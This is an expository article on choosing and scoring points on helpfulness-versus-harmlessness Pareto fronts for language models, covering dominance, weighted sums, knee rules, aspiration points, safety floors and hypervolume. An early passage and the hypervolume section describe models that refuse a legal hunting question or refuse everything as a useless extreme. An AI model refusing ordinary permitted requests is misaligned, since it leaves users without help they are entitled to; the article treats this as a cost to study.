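# Choosing and Scoring Points on Alignment Trade-off Fronts

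## Trade-off fronts and how they are drawn for language models

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After the model has learned from a large body of text, its developers usually train it further, in a stage called alignment, so that its answers suit the people who will use it. Two common goals are helpfulness, which means giving users what they ask for, and harmlessness, which means keeping dangerous, illegal or abusive material out of the answers. Past some point, a developer can get more of one only by giving up some of the other, so training yields a range of models with no single best one. The models in that range that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other form what economists and engineers call a Pareto front. The problem is older than language models. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement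 Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir, whose operators must store water for farmers and also keep the lake low enough to avoid floods.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict even on an everyday question. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model that accepts a stated balance between the two, and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals from ducks and rabbits to moose and bear, and recommended hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it gave much the same list but added advice to check local laws and carry the proper license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The refusal carries no risk, but it is useless to someone planning a legal hunting trip.

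### Dominance, the front and its two corners

A model's objective score is its average result on one objective over a set of prompts. Model a dominates model b if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. In symbols, J_i(a) ≥ J_i(b) for every i and J_i(a) > J_i(b) for some i, where J_i(a) is the score of model a on objective i. The Pareto front consists of the scores of the models that no other available model dominates.

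In an invented example, four models are scored from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order: A (9, 2), B (5, 5), C (2, 9) and D (4, 4). B dominates D because it scores higher on both, so nobody has a reason to run D. A, B and C are all on the front, and dominance gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

The ideal point on such a plot combines the best score found on each objective, here (9, 9). No model reaches it; one that did would dominate all the others and be the clear choice. The worst corner combines the lowest scores, here (2, 2), and analysts measure from it or from a point slightly below it. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes both corners from the highest and lowest rewards in its training data, and represents a user's preference as a direction leading away from the ideal point.

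A front describes a particular set of models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that nobody knows the true front for a real application, since better data, a better algorithm or a better starting model could raise every score. They plot the front of one training procedure. Fronts move as models improve. In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025), GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than the earlier o3, after OpenAI changed its training to reward the most helpful answer within safety limits. Helpfulness was averaged over safe answers only. When one model is better on both measures, a developer can choose between them without deciding how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

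### From preference vectors to a plot

Researchers first choose preference vectors, which are sets of non-negative weights that sum to one and represent how much each objective counts. Lee and colleagues used eleven for two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. For each vector, researchers need a model, or a setting of one model, intended for that balance. Each model answers the same test prompts, which Lee and colleagues took from BeaverTails, a public collection built for safety research.

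Paying people to judge every answer would be slow and expensive, so reward models score the answers instead. A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical score that predicts human judgment, and each objective has its own reward model. Lee and colleagues used two versions of GPT-2, a small and old language model, that other researchers had trained on human comparisons of assistant answers. One was trained on comparisons for helpfulness and the other on comparisons for harmlessness. Averaging each reward model's scores over the prompts gives two numbers per preference vector, which set the position of one dot on the plot. Eleven vectors give eleven dots, and the front consists of those that no other dot dominates.

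The axes of such a plot are thus average reward-model scores. "Harmlessness" on the axis means whatever the harmlessness reward model scores highly, including any errors in its scoring.

Whether there is a trade-off to plot also depends on the scorers. Lee and colleagues sampled answers from a model not yet trained toward either goal and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. On BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness scorers agreed on 26% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. On a summarization task, the scorers for summary quality and faithfulness to the source agreed on about 44%, and the front was short. With a different quality scorer, agreement hardly changed, yet their method's front shrank to a single point. The agreement rate is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the front, but the results show that some pairs of objectives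 leave a developer almost nothing to trade.

### Four ways to get the family of models

The oldest method is to do a separate training run for each weighting of the rewards. For a preference vector w, the developer trains the model to maximize the weighted sum of rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, then repeats the process for the next vector. Lee and colleagues counted about 102 hours of GPU time for their eleven runs on a fairly small, seven-billion-parameter model.

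Merging needs only one training run per objective. Rame and colleagues train one specialist for each reward, all from the same starting model, and average the specialists' parameters, weighted by the preference vector. Mixing at decoding also starts from specialists but leaves their parameters unchanged. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) choose each next token from a weighted combination of the specialists' predictions, which requires running all of them for every token. Conditioning puts the preference weights in the prompt. Lee and colleagues train a single model on requests that open with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and they report that this took 9 hours, compared with about 19 for merging.

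The recipes that need less training change what an intermediate point on the front represents. With one run per weighting, the model at (0.5, 0.5) is trained for that balance, whereas merging or mixing produces it through a combination rule, without training for that balance. Rame and colleagues defend merging with experiments in which the curve of merged models passed through the point they got by training directly on the average of the two rewards.

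### Linear scalarization and the hollow parts of a front

Scalarization is any rule that turns several objective scores into one number, and the weighted sum in these recipes is the linear kind. It is simple, and any model that maximizes a weighted sum with all weights positive lies on the front. But some models on the front maximize no weighted sum, as the four invented models show.

| Model | Scores (helpful, harmless) | Weights (0.7, 0.3) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.3, 0.7) |
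|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2) | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| B | (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | (2, 9) | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| D | (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

B scores 5 under every weighting, while the better of A and C always scores at least 5.5. So a developer who tries every weighting in order will see A, then C, but never B, even though B is on the front and is the only one of the three without a very low score.

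All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximizing the sum moves that line outward until it touches the last attainable point. A weighted sum can therefore find points where the front bulges outward, but not points in a hollow. *CRAFT* (2026), which deals with prompts that trade accuracy against length, explains that a weighted sum "commits to a single tangent of the front". Points that some weighting can reach are called "supported". Gu and colleagues observe that on an entirely hollow front, only the two endpoints are supported.

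*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tests linear weighting and the Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff) rule on a game with a known, hollow front, in which an agent trades the value of sunken treasure against the time spent reaching it. Linear weighting had trouble finding solutions in the hollow region. The Chebyshev rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, found several but not the whole front. With equal weights, this rule picks B from the table, since B falls 4 short of the ideal on each objective while A and C each fall 7 short on one. *Harmony Harness* (2026) also notes that the weighted Chebyshev rule works even if the front does not bulge, though the fronts in that work were so narrow that one candidate was best on both objectives.

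It is less clear how much this limit matters for language models. One way around it is to randomize. A company that tossed a coin for each conversation to choose between A and C would average (5.5, 5.5), which dominates B. Hayes and colleagues show that if such mixtures are allowed, the supported points are enough to build the whole front. They also warn that randomness is sometimes unacceptable, as when it would decide which medicine a patient gets. With the coin toss, a user asking about hunting would get either the full list or a refusal by luck, and the good average would satisfy neither the hunter nor the safety team.

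Linear weighting also has theoretical support. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) prove that sweeping the weights reaches the entire front in an idealized form of the usual training problem, where each objective includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model and training finds the exact optimum. Real training meets these conditions only approximately, since one network with limited capacity cannot represent every possible behavior. The published plots, at least, do not usually show hollows. Rame and colleagues found that their merged models lay above the straight line joining the two specialists, and Gu and colleagues claim only that hollow fronts may arise in alignment. It seems fair to treat hollows as a risk that a sweep of weights would not reveal, rather than as a known feature of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

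Even where linear weighting reaches the whole front, evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced models. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts and found that, with evenly spaced weights, the widest gap between neighboring points was about six times the narrowest. Their correction reduced the ratio to about three, though with batches of only 64 prompts the figure varied by more than its own size. A weight of 0.5 therefore need not land halfway along the front, and the developer can learn what balance it produces only by measuring the trained model.

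### Stating preferences before or after the search

That uncertainty affects when a developer should state a preference. They can do so before the search, by fixing the weight of each objective and training only for that balance, or afterward, by producing a range of models and choosing one based on their scores.

When people cannot easily put their preferences into a formula, Hayes and colleagues favor looking at the available trade-offs before choosing among them. An engineer who sets weights in advance must guess both what the real decision makers want and how the weights will affect the behavior. In their example, doubling the weight on power output does not double the power. They add that setting weights in advance leaves the decision to engineers when it should belong to, say, the government responsible for the reservoir. Computing a complete front can take a lot of computation, though,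 and much of it may interest no one, so they advise collecting whatever people already know about their preferences and using it to narrow the search.

Researchers disagree about which language-model methods count as before-the-search and which as after-the-search. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, present theirs as the first after-the-search method in the field. It trains several models together, without a preference vector, so that the group covers as much of the score space as possible. They class merging as a before-the-search method because it needs preference weights when the model runs. A year earlier, Rame and colleagues had described merging as selection after the fact, because a user can try many mixtures on test prompts without further training before choosing one. Both descriptions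 are accurate. The useful distinction for the person choosing is whether they can see the scores before they commit, and merging, mixing and conditioning all allow this even though each takes a preference vector as input.

### Choosing a point and scoring a set

After training a set of models, engineers choose an operating point, the single point at which a model will run. One rule is to look for a knee point, from which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on the other. Researchers also score the whole set to compare the fronts that different training methods produce. The usual score is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that is poor on every objective.

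Doing well at the second task does not guarantee doing well at the first. Hayes and colleagues note that one extra model at the far end of a front can add a lot of hypervolume even if no user wants it. Such models are easy to produce at both ends of an alignment front. At one end, as OpenAI remarks, "a model can be safe if it refuses everything", and at the other is a model that complies with everything.

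Suppose one method yields four models at (9, 2), (8, 3), (3, 8) and (2, 9), while a second method yields only model B, at (5, 5). Measured from zero on both scales, the four models dominate an area of 43 and B an area of 25, so the first method scores much higher by this measure. But a developer who requires at least 4 on both objectives for release can use only B.

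## Rules that pick one point: mathematical analysis

Eliminating dominated models leaves only those on the front, but a developer can usually release only one of them. Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed and devised many rules for turning a set of scores into one recommendation. The rules often disagree, and an example with five invented models shows why. In this example, a model's helpfulness score is the share of ordinary requests it answers usefully, and its harmlessness score is the share of dangerous requests it handles without causing harm. Its harmful rate is one minus its harmlessness score.

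| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.95 | 5% |
| B | 0.45 | 0.91 | 9% |
| C | 0.65 | 0.75 | 25% |
| D | 0.80 | 0.50 | 50% |
| E | 0.90 | 0.15 | 85% |

Each step from A to E loses more harmlessness per unit of helpfulness gained than the step before it. Moving from A to B gains 0.25 of helpfulness and loses 0.04 of harmlessness, while moving from D to E gains 0.10 and loses 0.35. The front bulges outward along its whole length, so each of the five models has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

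### Four definitions of a knee

Branke, Deb and colleagues (2004) argued that the most interesting points on a front are its knees, where the plotted front bends sharply. A developer at a knee has little reason to move along the front in either direction. However, Heidari, Qing and colleagues (2022) observe in *Finding Knees in Bayesian Multi-Objective Optimization* that there is no unique definition of a knee.

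The angle rule picks the sharpest corner. At each model, it compares the segment of the front that arrives from one neighbor with the segment that leaves for the other:

turn = arctan(c_out) − arctan(c_in),

where c is the harmlessness lost per unit of helpfulness gained along a segment. At B, c rises from 0.16 to 0.80, which is a turn of about 30 degrees. The front turns 20 degrees at C and 15 at D, so the knee is B. Li, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility*, point out that this angle uses only local information. Here a wider view makes no difference: with lines drawn from each model to A and E instead of to its neighbors, the turn is 50 degrees at B and 43 at C.

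The line rule, which Li and colleagues credit to Das, joins the two ends of the front with a straight line and picks the model that lies farthest beyond it. Let the most harmless model score (p₁, p₂) and the most helpful one (q₁, q₂), and let L₁ = q₁ − p₁ and L₂ = p₂ − q₂ be the ranges of the two scores. A model with scores (J₁, J₂) lies at a distance

d = [L₂(J₁ − p₁) + L₁(J₂ − p₂)] / √(L₁² + L₂²)

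from the line. The ranges in the example are 0.70 and 0.80. C lies 0.21 beyond the line, while B and D each lie about 0.16 beyond it, so this rule picks C.

Branke and colleagues also proposed to measure how much a decision maker would miss each point if it were gone. For a weight λ on helpfulness, the utility of a model x is U(x, λ) = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂. If x has the highest utility at that weight, its marginal utility is its lead over the runner-up, and otherwise it is zero. The average over random weights is the expected marginal utility:

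EMU(x) = average over λ of max(0, U(x, λ) − max U(y, λ)), where y ranges over the other models.

With all weights equally likely, E has the largest value, 0.011. B follows with 0.008, and the other three have about 0.003 each. E ranks first because it is the most helpful model, which gives it an advantage when nearly all the weight is on helpfulness, even though it gives harmful answers to 85% of dangerous requests. Among the three models between the ends of the front, the rule picks B.

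A knee can also be defined by sensitivity to the weights. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1, the best model changes from A to B and so on to E. On a smooth front, the knee is where the best model's scores change least for a given change in weight. On a front with only a few models, it is the model that stays best over the widest range of weights. B is best from 0.14 to 0.44 and C from 0.44 to 0.63, so sensitivity favors B, as the angle does.

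### The weighted sum inside the line rule

In the formula for d, only L₂J₁ + L₁J₂ differs from model to model. Dividing it by L₁L₂ gives J₁/L₁ + J₂/L₂, so the line rule is a weighted sum in which each objective's weight is one divided by its range. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) gives the general form, in which the weights are the components of the vector perpendicular to the line, or to the plane when there are more objectives. With three or more objectives, the weights can have mixed signs, and the rule would then reward a model for getting worse on an objective.

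A weighted sum contains an exchange rate. Here it is 0.80/0.70, so the line rule will give up as much as 1.14 points of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness. Moving from B to C loses only 0.80 points of harmlessness per point of helpfulness, so the rule picks C over B, although the harmful rate rises from 9% to 25%. The 1.14 figure comes from the gap between A and E, not from anyone's choice. E is so harmful that no developer would release it, and that harmfulness widens the gap.

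If the developer deletes E, the ends of the front become A and D. The ranges shrink to 0.60 and 0.45, and the exchange rate falls to 0.75. At that rate, the gain from moving from B to C no longer makes up for the loss, so deleting E, a model nobody wanted, changes the line rule's pick from C to B.

Chiu, Yen and Juan (2016), in *Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making in Multiobjective Optimization*, arrived at the same weights by comparing points in pairs. They express each gain or loss as a percentage of that objective's range and prefer the point with a positive net gain. In their example, a move that loses 20% on one objective and gains 15% on each of two others has a net gain of 10%, so it is worth making. They prove that the point that wins all these comparisons has the largest sum of scores, each divided by its objective's range. Accepting a 20% loss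 for two 15% gains is a preference, and in this method it depends on which points are available. The decision maker doesn't have to supply any preference values, which they count as an advantage.

Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp try to fix the dependence on the ends, which they consider poor anchors because trade-offs there are lopsided. Their method sets a limit on the trade-off and discards any end from which a developer could gain more than that many units of one objective for each unit given up on another. It then uses the best remaining point on each objective as the new anchor. They tested the method on an ellipsoid with three objectives. It cut away the intended regions when the objectives had equal ranges, but when the ranges were in the ratio 1 to 3 to 9, it worked only after they rescaled the scores.

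Someone must choose the limit for this repair, and the choice changes which point the rule picks. With scores scaled to their ranges, moving from A to B gains 7.1 units of helpfulness per unit of harmlessness lost, and moving from E to D gains 3.1 units of harmlessness per unit of helpfulness lost. A limit of 3 discards both ends, and the line rule picks C. A limit of 5 discards only A, and the rule, now using the line from B to E, narrowly picks D. The same rule has therefore picked B, C and D from the same front, depending on how the ends were treated.

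The line rule is a weighted sum, so it has the same trouble with hollows as other weighted sums. Chiu and colleagues show that it returns the two extremes on a front that is hollow throughout, and that all points tie on a perfectly straight front.

### The nearest point to the ideal

The ideal point in the example combines E's helpfulness with A's harmlessness, (0.90, 0.95). A natural rule is to pick the model that comes closest to it. Writing z for the ideal point, one can measure the distance as

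D_p = [Σᵢ ((zᵢ − Jᵢ)/Lᵢ)^p]^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how the shortfalls combine. With p = 1, they add up. With p = 2, the result is straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, only the largest shortfall counts, which gives the Chebyshev rule.

Chiu and colleagues prove that the version with p = 1 is the same as the line rule. The sum of the shortfalls is a constant minus the sum of J₁/L₁ and J₂/L₂, so minimizing the first sum maximizes the second. This explains a remark in *A Theoretical and Algorithmic Characterization of Bulge Knees* that the point of maximum bulge has good trade-offs and also lies close to the ideal.

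With exponents above 1, the rule is no longer a weighted sum. All three versions pick C from the five models. If E is removed, the version with p = 1 picks B, while straight-line distance and the Chebyshev rule still pick C because they penalize B's large shortfall in helpfulness more heavily. The developer would have to justify the choice of exponent on grounds other than the models and their scores.

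### The largest product of gains

Another rule multiplies the gains on each objective, measured from a bad corner r:

maximize (J₁ − r₁)(J₂ − r₂).

The product is the area of the rectangle between the corner and the model, which is also the hypervolume of a set containing only that model. A model with a very low score on either objective has a thin rectangle, so the rule favors balanced models without using weights. With the corner at (0, 0), the products are 0.49 for C, 0.41 for B and 0.40 for D, so the rule picks C.

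The choice of corner can change which point wins, just as the choice of weights can. Suppose the developer considers a harmlessness of 0.50 worthless and measures from (0, 0.5) instead. B now wins with 0.18 to C's 0.16, because raising the corner makes each remaining unit of harmlessness a larger fraction of the total. Heidari and colleagues, who use this rule as one of their two definitions of a knee, warn that the result depends on the corner. By default they use the worst scores found on the front. This makes the result depend on the extremes again, though in this example C wins under the default with or without E.

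Heidari and colleagues compared the product rule with the line rule on standard test problems. On the problems designed to have knees, the two rules generally chose different points, though often very close ones. Their choices were farther apart on a problem with a hollow front, where the line rule chose an extreme and the product rule chose a point near the middle. The same happens on the hollow front from the earlier example, with models at (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9). The products from zero are 18, 25 and 18, so the product rule picks the middle model, while the line rule picks an extreme.

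### Aspiration points

The rules so far choose a point from the geometry of the front, with little or no input from the decision maker. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, proposed that the decision maker name the scores they would like to reach, called an aspiration point, and showed that any such point, attainable or not, can replace weights. The idea draws on the economist Herbert Simon's account of decisions in practice, in which people set a target for each outcome and look for an option that meets the targets.

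Minimizing the distance to the target seems the obvious method, but it goes wrong when the target is too modest. Say the developer aims for (0.55, 0.60), and a sixth model, F, scores (0.55, 0.62). F is almost exactly on target, so it is the nearest. Yet C, at (0.65, 0.75), beats it on both objectives. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, replaces distance with an achievement function that keeps improving after it has reached the target. In its simplest form, for an aspiration point a, it is

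s(J) = minᵢ (Jᵢ − aᵢ) + ε Σᵢ (Jᵢ − aᵢ),

and the rule picks the model with the highest s.

The first term is the worst shortfall, or the smallest surplus if the model beats the target on every objective. The second term, with a small positive ε, breaks ties on the first so that the rule never picks a dominated model. With ε = 0.01, C scores 0.10 against the modest target and F scores almost zero. If the developer sets the target at (0.50, 0.90), the rule picks B with a score of −0.05, which is negative because no model meets the target. If the target is (0.70, 0.80), the rule picks C.

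The size of ε also limits which points the rule can choose. Wierzbicki shows that the rule never chooses a point where giving up one unit of an objective would gain more than M = 1 + 1/ε units of another. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 101 units. Given a suitable target, the rule can choose any point on the front within that limit, including points in a hollow. With a target of (6, 6), for instance, it picks the (5, 5) model from the earlier hollow front.

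Wierzbicki compares the software to a perfect staff working for a boss who sets targets. If the staff can't meet a target, they report how close they came, and if they can beat it, they keep improving on it. They don't argue with the targets or guess at the boss's deeper wishes. The boss looks at the result and may set a new target, so the method suits people who discover what they want by seeing what is possible.

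Units still matter in the achievement function. With an aim of (0.60, 0.90), B and C each fall 0.15 short on one objective, so the function's small second term decides the choice, in favor of C. Wierzbicki recommends dividing each difference by the distance from the target to the best available score. Those distances are 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmlessness, so a shortfall in harmlessness counts six times as much as an equal shortfall in helpfulness, and B wins by a wide margin. This scaling gives an objective more weight the closer its target is to the best available score. The developer may well have meant that, but they should know that the software assumes it.

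Decision makers can also give a reservation level, a score the chosen point should reach if at all possible. The function then rates each objective 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level, with a straight line between them. Suppose the reservation and aspiration levels are 0.30 and 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.85 and 0.95 for harmlessness. B's ratings are then 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.60 for harmlessness. A falls below the reservation level for helpfulness, and C, D and E fall below the one for harmlessness, so only B has a positive result. The developer thus sets the exchange rate openly, through two scores per objective that they can inspect.

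### A best score subject to a floor

A floor is simpler still. The developer fixes a minimum for one objective and maximizes the other:

maximize J₁ subject to J₂ ≥ c.

With a harmlessness floor of 0.90, only A and B qualify, and the rule picks B because it is more helpful. Models below the floor, such as E, do not affect the choice. OpenAI's reward for the most helpful answer within safety limits is similar, but it applies to single answers rather than a model's average.

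Under this rule, no gain in helpfulness can make up for harmlessness below the floor, and extra harmlessness above it counts for nothing. If the developer raises the floor from 0.90 to 0.92, the choice jumps from B to A and helpfulness falls from 0.45 to 0.20. With the floor at 0.90, a new model at (0.46, 0.90) would replace B, even though it is barely more helpful and gives ten harmful answers for every nine of B's. At a floor of 0.96 no model qualifies, so the rule selects nothing, whereas an aspiration point always selects a model. A developer can reduce the effect of these jumps by comparing the helpfulness lost at several floors before choosing one.

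### Changing the units

A change of units can be linear, as from fractions to percentages, or curved. The line rule picks the same point after a linear change. If every harmlessness score doubles, so does its range, and J₂/L₂ stays the same. The product rule also picks the same point, provided that the developer converts the corner along with the scores. Other rules need the scores on a common scale first. Li and colleagues note that the angle rules assume such a scale and that one is hardly ever available in real applications. In the example, halving every harmlessness score moves the sharpest corner (excluding the ends of the front) from B to D. Unscaled distance to the ideal is even more sensitive to units. With harmlessness in percent and helpfulness still a fraction, the nearest model is A. Expected marginal utility also depends on the units, since random weights on unscaled scores give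 more influence to the objective with the larger numbers.

A rule that rescales scores by their range can still pick a different point after a nonlinear change to one of the scores. A safety team might reasonably measure harmlessness as minus the logarithm of the harmful rate, so that halving the rate counts the same whether it falls from 50% to 25% or from 10% to 5%. With natural logarithms, models A to E score 3.00, 2.41, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.16. The order is unchanged, so the same five models make up the front. But the gap between A and B has grown relative to the gaps lower down, and the line rule switches from C to B. C now also sits in a slight hollow between B and D, so whether a front has a hollow can depend on how the developer expresses the scores.

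The table shows the results of applying seven rules to all five models, to the four models other than E, and to all five with harmlessness on the logarithmic scale. For rules that need a common scale, each score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over its range. The angle and marginal-utility rows exclude the ends of the front.

| Rule | All five | Without E | Logarithmic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
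| Sharpest angle | B | B | B |
| Farthest beyond the line | C | B | B |
| Expected marginal utility | B | B | B |
| Straight-line distance to the ideal | C | C | C |
| Largest product from the worst corner | C | C | B |
| Aspiration point (0.50, 0.90) | B | B | B |
| Harmlessness floor of 0.90 | B | B | B |

Only the floor rule is certain to pick the same point after any change to the scores that preserves their order, because it uses only that order. The other rules that pick the same point in this example just happen to do so. This matters for alignment because a reward model's score has no natural unit, so when different scales lead to different choices, a developer can't settle the disagreement by appealing to the true scale.

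### When a knee is good advice

The case for choosing a knee is strongest when the knee is sharp. For example, a model K at (0.80, 0.90), added to the original five, would dominate C and D. Moving from K to any other model gains at most 0.10 of helpfulness or 0.05 of harmlessness, and loses far more of the other. K is the best choice for anyone who would give up between 0.08 and 7.5 points of harmlessness for a point of helpfulness, whereas C, before K was added, was best only between 0.80 and 1.67. All the rules above now pick K, including the floor of 0.90 and every target in the examples. A developer who is unsure of their own exchange rate, or who must satisfy colleagues with different ones, loses little by choosing K.

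That argument applies only to the extent that different weightings favor the same model. A developer who cannot accept a harmful rate above 6% must still choose A over K. On the original front, even B, which is best for more weightings than any other model, is best for only about 31% of them. Software that reports a knee on that front will name a model without indicating that fewer weightings favor it than favor K.

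Some fronts have several knees. Li and colleagues note that many methods assume there is only one, and that most have at least one setting whose right value depends on the shape of the front. Their method compares each point with its neighbors, using the same range-scaled gains and losses as Chiu and colleagues, and reports every point that beats them. In tests on 134 problem instances, it performed about as well as five other methods when there was a single knee, and its advantage grew with the number of knees. When it returns several points, the developer still has to choose among them.

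Li and colleagues also question using software to find knees when there are only two objectives, since people can look at the plot. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is such a case. A plot would show the developer that the front bends gently, which a single recommended point would not show.

### How far apart the rules land on real systems

Paparella, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, applied several of these rules to search engines and recommendation systems, where one model must also be chosen from a front. They listed six properties that a selection rule should have, such as giving the same result every time and working with more than two objectives. None of the rules had all six. For example, the knee rule that counts how many random weightings favor each model could give different results from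 one run to the next.

For search, Paparella and colleagues trained 11 decision-tree ranking models and 5 neural networks, and measured each one's ranking quality and time per document on 6,306 queries. Among the tree models, the product rule picked a small, fast one with a quality score of 0.5179. Distance to the ideal and an equally weighted mean both picked a model that scored 0.5228 and took about eight times as long. Paparella and colleagues consider the slower model the better choice. But they had not rescaled the two objectives, and the times were tiny fractions of a second. The published distances equal one minus the quality score to four decimal places, so the distance rule in effect ignored speed. The product rule's weakness was that its choice depended on where they placed its corner. When they moved the corner farther from the front, this rule also picked a model at the end of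 the front.

They trained 48 versions of one recommendation system on data from Goodreads, a site for book readers. The objectives were recall (the share of relevant books that the system finds) and the share of recommendations that go to less popular books. This time they rescaled both objectives, and six rules picked five different versions.

| Rule | Recall | Share of less popular books |
|---|---|---|
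| Equally weighted mean | 0.0384 | 0.0485 |
| Largest product | 0.0433 | 0.0443 |
| Distance to the ideal, user by user | 0.0433 | 0.0443 |
| Distance to the ideal, on average scores | 0.0503 | 0.0363 |
| Distance to a separate target for each user | 0.0822 | 0.0108 |
| Best under the most random weightings | 0.0827 | 0.0096 |

From the top row to the bottom, recall more than doubles and the share of less popular books falls by four fifths. The equally weighted mean is equivalent to the line rule if the rescaling runs from one end of the front to the other. It had almost no basis for its choice, since the top two versions scored 0.2699 and 0.2686. On a second dataset, of Amazon music purchases, the six rules chose four different versions.

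Paparella and colleagues proposed the two user-by-user rules, which measure each user's distance from a target and combine the distances, because two systems with the same averages can treat individual users very differently. Using one target for everybody made little difference on Goodreads, where the average distance per user was 1.350 for the version chosen this way and 1.352 for the version whose average scores were nearest to the ideal. Setting each user's target from the popularity of the books they had read before moved the choice almost to the other end of the front. The choice of target affected the result far more than the distance formula did. Paparella and colleagues used existing records and did not ask readers which recommendations they preferred, so the experiment cannot show which of the five versions should have been deployed.

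## Hypervolume and other scores for a whole front: mathematical analysis

Dominance can compare whole sets of models as well as single ones. Set A dominates set B if, for every model in B, A has one that scores at least as high on every objective, and the reverse is not true. But Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*, point out that this is only a partial order, so dominance often does not determine which of two sets is better.

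Take two invented methods that yield three models each. Scores are again shares of requests, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Set | Most harmless | Middle | Most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.50, 0.80) | (0.65, 0.70) | (0.75, 0.55) |
| Q | (0.15, 0.98) | (0.60, 0.65) | (0.95, 0.10) |

P's middle model dominates Q's middle model. However, no model in P is as harmless as Q's most harmless model or as helpful as Q's most helpful one, so neither set dominates the other. To decide which set is better in such cases, researchers use scores such as hypervolume. Tu and colleagues mention a survey that counted more than fifty of these scores.

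### Computing hypervolume

Each model dominates the rectangle between its own scores and a bad corner r, the hypervolume reference point, as in the product rule. The hypervolume of a set of models is the area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

To compute it by hand for two objectives, sort the models from least to most helpful. Each model then adds a vertical strip. The strip is as wide as the model's gain in helpfulness over the previous model, and as tall as its harmlessness above the corner:

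HV = Σᵢ (J₁(i) − J₁(i−1)) × (J₂(i) − r₂), where J₁(0) = r₁.

Measured from the corner (0, 0), P has a hypervolume of 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.560, and Q has a hypervolume of 0.15 × 0.98 + 0.45 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.4745.

The hypervolume is fast to compute for two or three objectives. In *The Hypervolume Indicator*, Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) call the computation it requires its main drawback, because an efficient exact method for an arbitrary number of objectives is unlikely to exist.

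### What a higher score proves

If A dominates B, the region under A contains all of the region under B and more, so A has the larger hypervolume. Guerreiro and colleagues say that only hypervolume and scores based on it have this guarantee.

*Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) restricts the guarantee to the part of score space beyond the corner. A model that falls below the corner on any objective adds nothing to the score. With the corner at (0.2, 0.2), both of Q's end models add nothing, so Q scores the same as its middle model alone, even though the full set dominates that model.

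The converse of the guarantee is false, since P scores higher than Q with reference point (0, 0) but does not dominate it. P's higher score proves only that Q does not dominate P. When neither set dominates the other, hypervolume still ranks them, but the ranking depends on how much weight the measure gives each part of the front.

Hypervolume also depends on how many models each set contains, since adding a model never lowers it. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with the corner at (0, 0), five models placed as well as possible score 0.417, and eleven score 0.458. A researcher who went from five models to eleven would report a 10% improvement on the same front. Tu and colleagues prove that each extra model adds less to a larger set, so the effect fades as both sets grow. Noise in the scores also raises hypervolume.

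### The choice of corner

From the corner (−1, −1), P scores 3.110 and Q scores 3.4045, so Q is now ahead. No model has changed. Moving the corner from (0, 0) to (−t, −t) adds the following area to each set:

t × (best helpfulness + best harmlessness) + t².

The two best scores add up to 1.55 in P and 1.93 in Q. The sets tie when t is 0.225, and Q has the larger area from any corner farther out. Of a set's scores, only the best on each objective affects the added area, so a distant corner gives extreme models more weight. Q's most helpful model, which handles only 10% of dangerous requests safely, adds 0.035 to Q's area measured from (0, 0) and 0.385 measured from (−1, −1). Q's middle model adds 0.2475 in both cases, because its neighbors, not the corner, bound the area only it dominates.

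Percentages are no more stable. P leads by 18% when the corner is (0, 0), but Q leads by 9% from (−1, −1) and by 3% from (−10, −10). In the last case, both sets share so much area that the difference between them is a small fraction of the total. A reported gain of 5% in hypervolume therefore means little unless the corner is known.

For shares of requests, zero is a natural worst value. Reward-model scores have no such floor, so researchers need a convention. A common rule takes the worst value on each objective and subtracts a tenth of the range:

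rᵢ = minᵢ − 0.1 × (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

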